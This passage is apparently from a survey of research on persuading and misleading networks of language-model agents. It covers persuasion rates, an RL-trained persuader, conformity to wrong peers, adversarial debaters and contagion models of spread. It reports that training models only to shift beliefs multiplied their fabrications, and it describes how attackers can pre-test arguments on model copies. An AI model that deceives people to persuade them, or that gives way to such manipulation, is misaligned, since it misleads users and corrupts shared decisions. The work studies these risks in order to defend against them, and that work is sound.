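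A second task measured whether the persuader could manipulate the voter's decision. The rates were lower, from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for Doubao. Doubao rose from last to first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first to seventh. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models generally yield too easily. But these rates measure how well each model persuades, and a particularly compliant voter would raise all of them.

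### Training a persuader

Most of these attackers relied only on a prompt. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many messages and is trained toward those that earn a reward, can produce better attackers. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader against a single listener, Qwen3-14B. Rewarding only the final decision would make it hard to tell which message helped, so the method also uses estimates of the listener's unspoken beliefs after each turn.

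The trained persuader convinced Qwen3-14B, the model it was trained against, in 52% of conversations. With two models not used in its training, it succeeded in 75% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 45% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of conversations. Luna may be easier to persuade in general, so its higher rate doesn't show that the training worked better on Luna than on Qwen. But the trained persuader beat every persuader that had only a prompt, against each of the three listeners, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to Qwen.

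The belief estimates also help to distinguish persuasion from politeness. Both the trained and the untrained persuader made the listener feel heard, but the listener's openness to the proposal became positive only with the trained one and stayed negative throughout with the untrained one. However, the training rewarded such estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a measure the persuader was never trained to improve.

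Training for persuasion also encourages lying. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for how far it shifted the receiver's belief. Fabrications per game more than quadrupled, and distinct misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. This is to be expected when the reward ignores how the model shifts the belief, since deception had the largest effects in Smith and colleagues' experiments. An owner who trains an assistant only to win negotiations could make it deceptive without meaning to.

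### Reasoning, length and repetition

An agent can be more persuasive when it shows the reasoning that led to its answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general-knowledge questions that the listener had first answered correctly. The persuader argued for a particular wrong option. Showing its reasoning raised the persuasion rate, the fraction of cases in which the listener adopted that option, by 21 points on average. Listeners that reasoned before replying were persuaded less often, by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

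Zhao and colleagues then replaced the persuader's reasoning with padding or a repeated conclusion of the same length.

| Text added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Adding real reasoning to a message raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, but padding alone raised it by 16.0, and repeating the conclusion raised it more than reasoning did. Most of the gain is therefore hard to attribute to the argument. The content still mattered, since messages with another model's reasoning persuaded less often than messages with nothing added, probably because that reasoning often contradicted the persuader's conclusion.

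Zhao and colleagues' listeners seem to treat repetition within a single message as evidence, much as averaging agents do with repetition across rounds. This complicates the explanation for Dhayalkar's simulations, where a thousand stubborn agents repeating "95%" had little effect. However, Zhao and colleagues' listeners also received a written argument, so repetition may be able to strengthen an argument but not replace one.

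The exact rates warrant caution. The right answer was always option A and the persuader's was always option D. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two, the rates changed but the differences between models held. They also measured the listener's choice immediately after one message. They acknowledge that this shows the listener adopted a label, and that the change of belief may not last.

Other experiments also found that longer arguments are more persuasive. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the opinions of five peers, one of which defended a wrong answer. The agent's accuracy fell as that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent defended a true answer and another a false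 one, in 30 to 300 words, and a judge built on the same model chose between them. Even small models wrote false arguments that beat the true ones, and the judge was often highly confident in its mistake. Longer texts may also contain more or better arguments, and only Zhao and colleagues' use of padding separates the effect of length from that of content.

### Apparent expertise and the number of dissenters

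Ko and colleagues also varied how expert the dissenting peers seemed by running them on larger or smaller models than the listener's, without giving them titles. More capable peers misled the listener more. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a persuader's general ability made little difference, while weaker listeners were clearly easier to persuade. The results may differ because Ko and colleagues used harder questions. On an easy question, even a strong model has trouble making a good case for the wrong answer. Ko and colleagues' method also can't separate the effect of seeming expert from the effect of better arguments, because a larger model supplies both.

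Job titles seem to matter less reliably. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, attributed false claims to a supervisor. On factual questions, this made Mistral 7B more resistant and Llama 3.3-70B less so. The share of cases in which the model did not switch to the wrong answer rose from 8.9% to 27.4% for Mistral and fell from 45.3% to 31.6% for Llama.

The number of wrong peers had a sharper effect. Most of the models Ko and colleagues tested withstood one or two wrong peers out of five, but their accuracy collapsed when three were wrong. With all five wrong, Gemma 3 12B answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly.

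Either counting votes or averaging beliefs could produce a collapse when three of the listener's five peers are wrong. Suppose every agent is certain of its answer and the listener would be right on its own. If the listener takes a share m of its new belief from its peers, weighted equally, the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.6m. It beats the right answer when that weight exceeds one half, which happens when m is above 5/6, so less than 1/6 of the listener's new belief comes from its own view.

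The prompt's instruction to integrate peers' opinions may partly explain this. Following three peers out of five is sensible for an agent with no reason to suspect any of them. But with five honest peers, accuracy stayed about the same as without peers or rose slightly, so listeners had much more accuracy to lose than to gain by following their peers.

### Asking for confidence

When people state how sure they are of a belief, they tend to hold it more strongly. Huang, Kwak and An tested whether stating confidence also makes language models harder to persuade. Six models answered yes-or-no questions and then received up to four misleading messages, with or without a request to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. The request made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, but some smaller models became more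 resistant.

This finding is relevant to the networks that the anchored model fits well. Abedini and colleagues ask every agent for its probabilities in every round, which could have made some agents easier to sway. Their attack success rates may therefore be too high for agents that exchange arguments without stating probabilities. Because asking for probabilities makes some models easier to sway and others harder, each model would need its own correction.

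Huang, Kwak and An took more care than most to separate a changed answer from a polite reply. After each message, they asked the yes-or-no question separately and left this exchange out of the conversation, so a model that rejected the claim in words but had changed its answer counted as persuaded. This method doesn't rule out compliance. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, made 82.5% of its changes after the first message, and on average kept its answer in only 3.5% of cases. It resisted more when the message was polite or contained statistics. A model that changes its answer so quickly after almost any message is probably complying with the latest text, so its changes are weak evidence about which arguments persuade.

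### Openness to corrections

The messages in that experiment were all misleading, so a model that never changed its mind would have got a perfect score. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested both misleading and correct messages. GPT-4o first answered 55.9% of a set of difficult questions correctly. Its accuracy was 27.3% after three rounds of misleading messages and 93.5% after three rounds of correct ones. It gave up 51% of its right answers when misled and 85% of its wrong ones when corrected.

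Models are often less sure of the answers they get wrong, and a weakly held answer is easier to change whatever the message says, so the gap between these two figures doesn't show that models can recognise the truth. The result still shows that susceptibility varies, whereas the formulas treat it as one fixed number. If agents accept corrections more readily than falsehoods, honest peers have an advantage that the attacker's share leaves out. Most of the experiments on pairs measure only harm, but Robinson and colleagues' work on vigilance, which tested good and bad advice together, supports measuring the response to both.

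Agents also abandon correct answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025), debates lowered accuracy over time, even in some groups where strong models outnumbered weak ones, because agents often agreed with a peer's flawed reasoning instead of challenging it. Estimating an attacker's effect therefore requires a comparison with the same discussion without the attacker.

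### One adversary in a debate

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put a single persuasive adversary into debates between language models. The adversary used coherent, confident and misleading arguments, with no hidden instructions or technical tricks. Accuracy fell by 10–40%, and consensus on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. The rise in consensus suggests that the adversary drew the other agents toward its answer, because agents that were merely confused would have scattered over different wrong answers. It can't show whether the arguments themselves or their repetition over several rounds had this effect.

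Two techniques that normally improve a model's answers made the attack more effective. In best-of-N, a model writes several candidate texts and keeps the strongest. In retrieval-augmented generation, it looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Both made flawed arguments seem more credible, and retrieval did so even when the documents were poor. An agent that treats citations as a sign of quality will be easy to mislead this way.

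Kraidia and colleagues also found that adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. In a complete network of anchored agents that divide their attention equally, extra honest agents should reduce the attacker's share of influence. The finding suggests that real agents don't divide their attention equally and that a convincing speaker keeps much of its weight in a larger group. Weak anchoring would have a similar effect.

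### The same weakness in many copies

The average persuasion rate in single exchanges doesn't show how often agents fail together. Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of persuading any given agent, and the agents decide by majority without hearing one another's replies. If their failures are independent, the argument wins a majority of five agents 16% of the time, and a majority of 101 agents less than once in 10,000 attempts. If all the agents are copies of one model that respond identically, an argument that persuades one agent persuades the whole group, so it wins 30% of the time at any group size. In both cases, the argument persuades 30% of the agents on average.

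When the agents are copies of one model, an attacker who can run that model can also test arguments in private and send only one that has worked. If each argument has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tries sixty has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker facing many unfamiliar models would have to guess how each one responds.

Real copies are less alike than this, because their owners give them different instructions and their replies contain some randomness. There is also little evidence that a shared model makes agents easier to persuade. In several of Ko and colleagues' tasks, adversaries built on Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to listeners from the Qwen family than adversaries built on GPT-4o did. The researchers suggest that arguments are more convincing when their style is similar to the listener's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success against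 its own copy in the research setting fits this explanation, but that model was also good at persuading other models.

Using different models helps a network resist persuasion only if the persuader usually fails against individual agents. If it succeeds 60% of the time against each agent and its failures are independent, it would win a majority of 101 agents about 98% of the time, compared with 60% if the agents were identical copies that all responded alike. The persuader trained on Qwen3-14B succeeded 52%, 75% and 45% of the time against three models from different developers. If these three voted and its failures against them were independent, it would win a majority 61% of the time, slightly more than its 57% average against them individually.

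## When influence is passed on beyond the first listeners

A persuaded agent can repeat the argument to its own contacts, so a claim can reach agents that never hear from the attacker. A persuasion cascade is a change of position that spreads this way. Influence also travels along chains in the averaging models, but there each agent changes its position only partly. In the models below, an agent either holds a claim or doesn't, and whether the claim spreads depends on what it takes to make an agent switch.

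Suppose the six stargazing assistants form a ring, each exchanging messages only with its two neighbours, and one of them never stops arguing for the city hotel. If an assistant switches as soon as one neighbour supports the hotel, two assistants switch in the first round, two more in the second and the last one in the third. If an assistant switches only when both neighbours support the hotel, nobody ever switches, because each of the stubborn assistant's neighbours has another neighbour who prefers the valley. Sociologists call the first kind of spread, which needs only one contact, simple contagion, and the second, which needs several contacts, complex contagion.

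### When one contact is enough

The standard model of one-contact spread comes from the study of infectious diseases. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a chance β of convincing each neighbour that doesn't, and a chance δ of dropping the claim. An agent that drops it can take it up again later.

Let pᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i holds the claim after t rounds. The adjacency matrix A has Aᵢⱼ = 1 if agents i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. While few agents hold the claim, two neighbours rarely convince the same agent at once, so the chances roughly add up:

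pᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) pᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)

For certain patterns of chances, called eigenvectors, adding up the neighbours' chances multiplies every agent's chance by the same number, the eigenvalue λ. Such a pattern keeps its shape and changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ each round. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, outlasts all the others. The claim therefore dies out if 1 − δ + βλ₁ is below 1, which means

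β/δ < 1/λ₁

The condition works even if many agents believe the claim at the start. Two neighbours sometimes convince the same agent, and some attempts go to agents that already believe, so the formula never underestimates the true chances. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008) proved in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* that 1/λ₁ is the exact threshold for networks of any shape, if neighbours' states are treated as independent. Below this threshold, the number of believers shrinks exponentially.

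In a ring, every agent has two neighbours. If all agents have the same chance of holding the claim, adding up the neighbours' chances gives twice that chance, so λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. In a star with 100 leaves, if the hub's chance is x and each leaf's is y, the neighbours' chances add up to 100y for the hub and x for each leaf. Each sum is λ times the agent's own chance if 100y = λx and x = λy, so λ² = 100. The largest eigenvalue is 10, and the threshold is 0.1.

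A ring of 101 agents has 101 links and a star of 101 has 100, so the difference comes from how the links are arranged. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. The claim then shrinks by a tenth each round in the ring, while in the star it initially grows by 30%. (The value for the star is only approximate. The leaves all depend on the same hub, so their states are far from independent. As Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016) note in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, a ratio below 1/λ₁ guarantees that the claim dies out quickly, but in a star this can also happen at somewhat higher ratios.)

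Any network whose largest hub has k links contains a star with k leaves, and extra links can't lower λ₁, so λ₁ is at least √k. With a hub of 10,000 links, the threshold is at most 0.01. If the largest hub keeps growing as the network grows, the threshold shrinks toward zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found that the threshold vanishes in networks where a few nodes have an enormous number of links, such as the internet. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) extended the result to any network whose largest hub grows without limit. But some of these networks keep a threshold above zero if agents that drop a claim can never take it up again, probably because a hub and its leaves can no longer keep convincing one another.

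*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* points out that even when the threshold is zero, only an exponentially small share of agents holds the claim at any time if the spreading rate is low. For networks grown by preferential attachment, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani put this share at about 2e^(−δ/(mβ)), where m is the smallest number of links an agent has. With m = 2, about 1.3% of agents hold the claim when β/δ is 0.1, and fewer than one in 10,000 do when it is 0.05. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) adds that every finite network has a threshold above zero.

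Ordinary agents eventually drop the claim, but a stubborn agent never does, so the claim cannot disappear. Below the threshold, it still doesn't spread far. In a long ring with a ratio of 0.25, each ordinary agent's long-run chance of holding the claim is at most a quarter of the sum of its two neighbours' chances. This limits the chance to 0.27 next to the stubborn agent, 0.07 two places away and 0.02 three places away. On average, the stubborn agent has less than one follower at any time, however long it argues. Well above the threshold, a claim can persist for a very long time without the stubborn agent, which could leave after the first few conversions.

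*Agent Smith* (2024) was an early application of this model to AI agents, with a harmful input spreading instead of an argument. Its agents chat in random pairs, and the agent that asks the questions can infect the one that answers, but not the reverse. Since an agent asks in about half of its chats, an infection that starts small grows only if β/2 is greater than δ.

### One false claim among honest agents

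Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted the one-contact model to teams of language-model agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration into one agent's instructions and counted the agents that later relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of six common agent frameworks, the error spread to every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

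| Topology | Transmission β | Recovery δ | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had adopted it. With δ this close to zero, almost any network with two-way links is above the threshold, so the topology mostly affected how fast the error spread. But the threshold is a poor guide to one-way chains, because it only indicates whether a claim can keep circulating. If each agent passes its work on and nothing flows back, every eigenvalue of A is zero, and the formula classifies the chain as safe at any β. An error can still travel from the first agent to the last, as it did in these experiments, and spoil the final product.

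In the two frameworks with a star topology, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started at the hub reached 100% of agents in both frameworks, while one that started at a leaf reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The fitted model does not easily explain this difference. If links carried errors equally well in both directions, with β = 0.67 and no recovery, an error at a leaf would usually reach the hub within two rounds and then spread to all the other agents. The hub agents must therefore have been much harder to convince than the leaves, perhaps because agents treat a supervisor's messages as instructions and a worker's as reports.

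In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates between three honest agents, one or more of which had read a false passage about the question. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but never talked. With one misinformed agent, the debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions its accuracy was 7 to 12 percentage points lower. A misinformed agent can win over the other two in a debate, whereas they would outvote it if they never heard from it. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate often beat the vote without discussion, by up to 24 points if the debaters also decided by voting.

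Misinformed agents had more chances to convert their peers because they disagreed with them much more often, in 50–93% of pairs compared with 7–39% for uninformed agents. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's false answer than any other dissenting peer's answer. Speaking order also mattered. Others adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

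These debates probably show more harm than the average false passage would cause, because the researchers used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, but three agents are too few for a long cascade. In longer pipelines, errors also change form as agents reuse them. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed invented figures that became the basis of calculations, then part of a narrative and finally an approved conclusion. The chance that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 48.3% at the second. A model with a constant δ can't represent this change, because a constant δ makes an old error as easy to drop as a new one.

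Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. When they intervened at the second step, the team had produced one round of work containing the error, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth. This is weak evidence, because the amount of faulty work is bound to grow until someone intervenes, whether or not a late correction succeeds.

A group can also agree on an error without a cascade. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reach a false consensus. Agents may conform to what the others seem to think, or agents built on the same model may make the same mistake independently. Telling these apart requires a comparison with agents that never talk, like the silent vote in the debate study.

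### What gets lost along a chain

An argument may become weaker or stronger when another agent retells it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by placing an intermediary between the persuader and the final listener. In one chain of models, the persuader convinced the listener of a wrong factual answer in 54.2% of cases when it spoke directly, but in 19.6% when Llama-3-8B relayed the argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the intermediary repeated the conclusion but failed to reconstruct the reasoning.

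Losses like this still allow a cascade if each convert talks to enough agents. If both steps in that chain were equally hard, each would succeed about 44% of the time, since 0.44² is roughly 0.196. A convert would then need at least three new listeners to produce more than one new convert on average. If each agent had only one listener, the same argument would persuade the fifth agent in about 2% of cases.

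Retelling did not weaken arguments about matters of opinion in the same way. In one such chain, the success rate was nearly the same directly (63.9%) and through the intermediary (65.5%). The researchers then tried longer chains that began with Llama-3-8B and ended with DeepSeek-R1.

| Steps from persuader to listener | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
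| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, with intermediaries in another order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

The rise from 10.9% to 31.7% may be mainly because the last intermediary, a different model from the original persuader, argued better, rather than because there were more steps. DeepSeek-R1 receives messages only from that last intermediary. The drop to 22.2% when the intermediaries were reordered fits this explanation. So a weak persuader can gain influence by convincing a stronger one, at least on matters of opinion.

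### When several contacts are needed

Some changes are worth making only if others make them too. An assistant gains little from a new booking protocol that none of its contacts use. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) models such choices as a game in which each player picks one of two actions and must use it with all its neighbours. Two neighbours get q each if both keep the old action, 1 − q each if both use the new one, and nothing if their actions differ. If a share x of a player's neighbours use the new action, the player averages x(1 − q) per neighbour by using it too and (1 − x)q by keeping the old one. The new action is at least as good when x ≥ q, so q is the share of neighbours that must have switched before a player follows.

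Morris defines a network's contagion threshold as the largest q at which the new action can spread from some finite group to an infinite population. In a network with a higher threshold, actions that need more support can spread.

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, each player with two neighbours | 1/2 |
| Flat grid, four neighbours | 1/4 |
| Flat grid with diagonals, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
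| Row of groups of m players, all linked within a group, each player also linked to one player in each adjacent group | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy, each player with m subordinates | 1/(m + 1) |

No network has a threshold above 1/2. If q is above 1/2, a player switches only when more than half of their neighbours already have. Each switch therefore reduces the number of links between players who have switched and players who haven't, because it removes more of these links than it adds. That number starts out finite and can't keep falling, so the spread must stop.

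Tightly knit groups block spread that requires several contacts. If every member of a group has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group, no member can have the share q outside it that it needs to switch. Nobody in the group will switch first, even if everyone outside has switched. For example, in a row of groups of nine, each player has eight neighbours in its own group and one in each adjacent group. When one adjacent group switches, each player sees one neighbour in ten using the new action, so an action with q above 0.1 does not spread to the next group. For the same reason, such groups also keep an action they have already adopted.

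The sociologist Duncan Watts gave a condition in 2002 for a single agent to set off a cascade through a large random network. Suppose an agent has just switched, and follow one of its links to a neighbour. If a fraction p_k of all agents have k links and the average is z, this neighbour has k links with probability k·p_k/z, because an agent with many links is at the end of more of them. Let f_k be the chance that one converted contact is enough to convert an agent with k links. A neighbour that converts can then pass the change on through its other k − 1 links. The number of new links grows from step to step if

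Σₖ k(k − 1) f_k p_k / z > 1

Consider a random network where half the agents have three links, half have five, and each agent switches once a fifth of its contacts have switched. One converted contact is enough to switch any agent, and the sum is (3·2·0.5 + 5·4·0.5)/4 = 3.25, so a single agent can start a cascade. If the agents with five links had nine instead, they would need two converted contacts. They would no longer count toward the sum, which would fall to (3·2·0.5)/6 = 0.5, and the cascade would stop. The same extra links would help spread a claim that every agent accepts from a single contact.

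When one contact is enough to convince an agent, hubs speed up the spread of a claim because they have many contacts, so they hear it early and pass it on widely. Hubs are hard to convince if an agent adopts a claim only after a fixed share of its contacts have. At a share of 0.2, a hub with 100 contacts needs 20 of them to adopt the claim first, while a leaf needs only one. If the threshold is instead a fixed number of contacts, such as two, hubs are easy to convince because an agent is more likely to have two adopters among 100 contacts than among three.

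Shortcuts across the network also speed up claims that need one converted contact, but they can stall claims that need two. In a long ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side, two adjacent converts are enough to spread a two-contact claim to everyone, because the next agent on either side always hears from both of the last two converts. If the same number of links connected random pairs instead, few agents would hear from two converts at once, and the claim would probably stop spreading. A one-contact claim would travel faster over the random links because they reach distant parts of the network sooner.

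### Which kind language models resemble

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how many followed accounts it takes to influence a language model. They told agents built on a small model, Mistral 7B, to act as social media users who want as much engagement as possible. Each agent saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of supporters among them.

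No fixed share or number of supporting contacts determined whether an agent shared a post. When two of ten contacts supported a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 did, it shared it 20–94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows how much support it took before an agent was more likely than not to share.

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
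|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

Swaying a hub of this kind takes more supporters than swaying an agent with few contacts, but the number needed grows more slowly than the number of contacts. The hub is therefore easier to sway than it would be if a fixed share of its contacts had to agree. In populations of 1,000 agents, cascades generally started more easily in networks with a few large hubs than in random networks with a similar number of links.

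The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. With one supporter among three contacts, an agent shared a post in favour of gun ownership 82% of the time, and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. If every agent in a random network had three contacts, the sum in Watts's condition would be 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 for the gun post and at most 0.46 for the others. The same model would therefore share the gun post after one contact had shared it, but the others only after several had. In simulations on a sparse random network, the gun post jumped to 73% of the network when 1.6% of agents started with it, while the other posts spread only gradually as the starting share rose.

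Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory, so each time another contact shared the post, they reconsidered it as if they had never refused. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each exposure would have a 41% chance of sharing by the fifth. An agent that remembers its refusals may stick to them, or it may take the growing support as a reason to give in, so it is hard to apply these results to agents with a long context.

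In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested whether agents would believe a claim, rather than share it, using forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. Each agent learned how many of ten peers accepted the forecast. The chance that it would accept the forecast too followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers accepted and then rising steeply, as expected when spread requires several contacts. With Mistral 7B, agents became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast when about two peers accepted it, but an implausible one took almost ten. The S-shape partly reflects the instructions, because the standard prompt told agents to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless it was clearly false.

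The kind of spread depended on the prompt. With the smaller of the two models, Qwen2.5-3B, agents described as credulous accepted even implausible forecasts from a single peer, while agents described as sceptical and independent never accepted any. With the standard prompt and a claim of middling plausibility, networks of 30 agents showed the pattern expected of several-contact spread, with the forecast reaching an average of 67% of agents in tightly clustered networks and 43% in random ones. In such borderline cases, identical conditions led to near-total acceptance in some runs and very little in others, so a single run is a poor measure of the risk.

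Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations convert the share of an agent's neighbours who believe the forecast into a number out of ten, so one believer among two neighbours counts the same as five among ten. That assumption failed in Baumann and Starnini's measurements. A model that ignored the number of contacts predicted that almost any starting group could set off a cascade in a network with large hubs, but the real agents needed a starting group of 6–15% of the population. The advantage of clustered networks is probably real, but its size may differ for agents that see their actual number of contacts.

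These experiments gave agents a count of supporters but no arguments. When agents read a written argument, one contact can be enough, as it often was in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Agents can need more contacts when their peers disagree, since most of the models Ko and colleagues tested gave way only when a majority of their peers were wrong. Language models thus seem to need only one contact when they hear a good argument and little else, but several when they can see that many of their peers disagree. People may need more support than language models do. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) found that language-model agents adopted new policies and technologies at a lower share of adopters than human subjects did.

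Owners in an open population write their own agents' prompts, so credulous and careful agents will share the same network. Suppose a careful assistant switches to the city hotel only when two of its three contacts support that choice, and two of those contacts are credulous. The stubborn assistant convinces each credulous contact with one message. The careful assistant then sees two supporters and switches, which meets its own standard even though both supporters are repeating the same source.

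## Rival persuaders and self-interested agents

An open population can contain more than one agent that won't change its position. One stargazing assistant may always argue for the city hotel while another, on its owner's instructions, always argues for the valley, and the other four hear both. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compared 4,400 simulated discussions, half with a single persuader and half with two on opposite sides.

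### One persuader or two

The agents discussed 55 policy statements, for example that cities should ban private cars from their centres. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The five networks were copied from Twitter and had 18 to 42 agents each. The first persuader always had the most-followed position. The second, if there was one, sat relatively far from the first. In each of ten rounds, agents read a feed of up to ten posts with replies and could post, comment, repost, like or follow.

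After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent a question with seven options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They turned the probabilities the model gave these options into a belief between 0 and 1. The persuaders' beliefs stayed at 1 (for the statement) or 0 (against it).

The densest network had 65% of all possible links, and the other four had 10–26%. The table shows the share of agents whose belief rose by at least 0.1, meaning they moved towards the persuader who supported the statement.

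| Model | One persuader, densest | One persuader, sparser | Two persuaders, densest | Two persuaders, sparser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

The study's explanation is that peers' messages outweigh a lone persuader's in a dense network, but when there are two persuaders, the many links reinforce whichever side gets ahead. But the way the researchers assigned starting beliefs could more simply explain at least the first half of the table.

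When there was one persuader, they scored each agent by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the persuader would visit it. They then rescaled the scores into starting levels of agreement, from 0.9 for the closest agent to 0.1 for the furthest. In the densest network, nearly all agents began in moderate or strong agreement with the persuader. An agent that already agrees almost completely can't increase its agreement by another 0.1, however good the messages are. The peers who supposedly drowned out the persuader also mostly shared its view.

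With two persuaders, the starting beliefs centred on 0.5, which left them room to move either way. This could remove the dense network's disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why that network then had an advantage. The models' own leanings may be part of the reason. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both leaned against the statements in only one of eleven subject areas, so beliefs that began near neutral would tend to rise anyway.

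The prompts also favoured the lone persuader. Each agent's prompt describes its stance in words, but in the runs with one persuader, the lowest stance described is neutral and open to other perspectives, so even an agent with a belief of 0.1 gets that description. Every run included a persuader, so nobody knows how far these agents would have moved without one.

### Back to the model's own view

The researchers also asked each model about every statement without any network, persona or messages. With one persuader, average beliefs generally moved from this default view towards the persuader, but with two, they ended much closer to the default. Average beliefs ended high on all four models in discussions of climate and economic policy, and low in discussions of cultural norms.

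The formula for several stubborn agents would not predict these differences between topics. It places each ordinary agent between the two persuaders according to the attention weights alone, so a carbon tax and family obligations should give the same result unless attention changes with the topic. The results fit better with the idea that two opposed persuaders roughly cancel each other out and agents return to the underlying model's view. If so, a rival persuader would protect a group only where the model's own view is sound.

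Competition also made beliefs less steady. On GPT-4o, 57.8% of agents in the two-persuader runs started neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 69.6%. Theory predicts fluctuation when agents keep hearing from opposed stubborn peers, but this measure overstates it. It counts only agents that started neutral, and many more did so with two persuaders. Two changes are also likely by chance. A belief that moved up or down at random in each of ten rounds would change direction at least twice 98% of the time.

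The rival's gains are clearer in the final beliefs. On GPT-4o, the share of agents that ended up opposing the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two.

The effect of a persuader's technique may depend on whether the persuader has a rival. On the GPT models, messages that relied on warmth and common ground were associated with a success rate 10 to 13 percentage points higher for a lone persuader, but 3 to 7 points lower when there were two. However, persuaders chose their appeals largely by topic, so the appeals may not have caused the difference.

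### Direct and relayed messages

The study's title attributes persuasion to cascades. The researchers tested this by counting how many messages each agent received directly from a persuader and how many reached it through a peer that currently sided with that persuader. They then estimated the change in belief associated with each additional message of either kind in that round. The table gives the results for two persuaders, in thousandths of the belief scale.

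| Message | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, for the statement | +5.5 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Direct, against | −6.9 | −5.5 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
| Relayed, for | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Relayed, against | −1.7 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −5.3 |

Over ten rounds, the direct messages add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. The relayed messages against the statement add up to only 0.015 to 0.053. A cascade grows only if each convert wins over more than one other agent on average, and a shift of 0.05 would rarely move even one agent to the other side.

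The direct effects kept their signs and remained statistically significant under every set of controls. But relayed messages against the statement no longer had a significant effect on any model after the researchers controlled for network and topic. The effect returned when they also controlled for each agent's previous belief.

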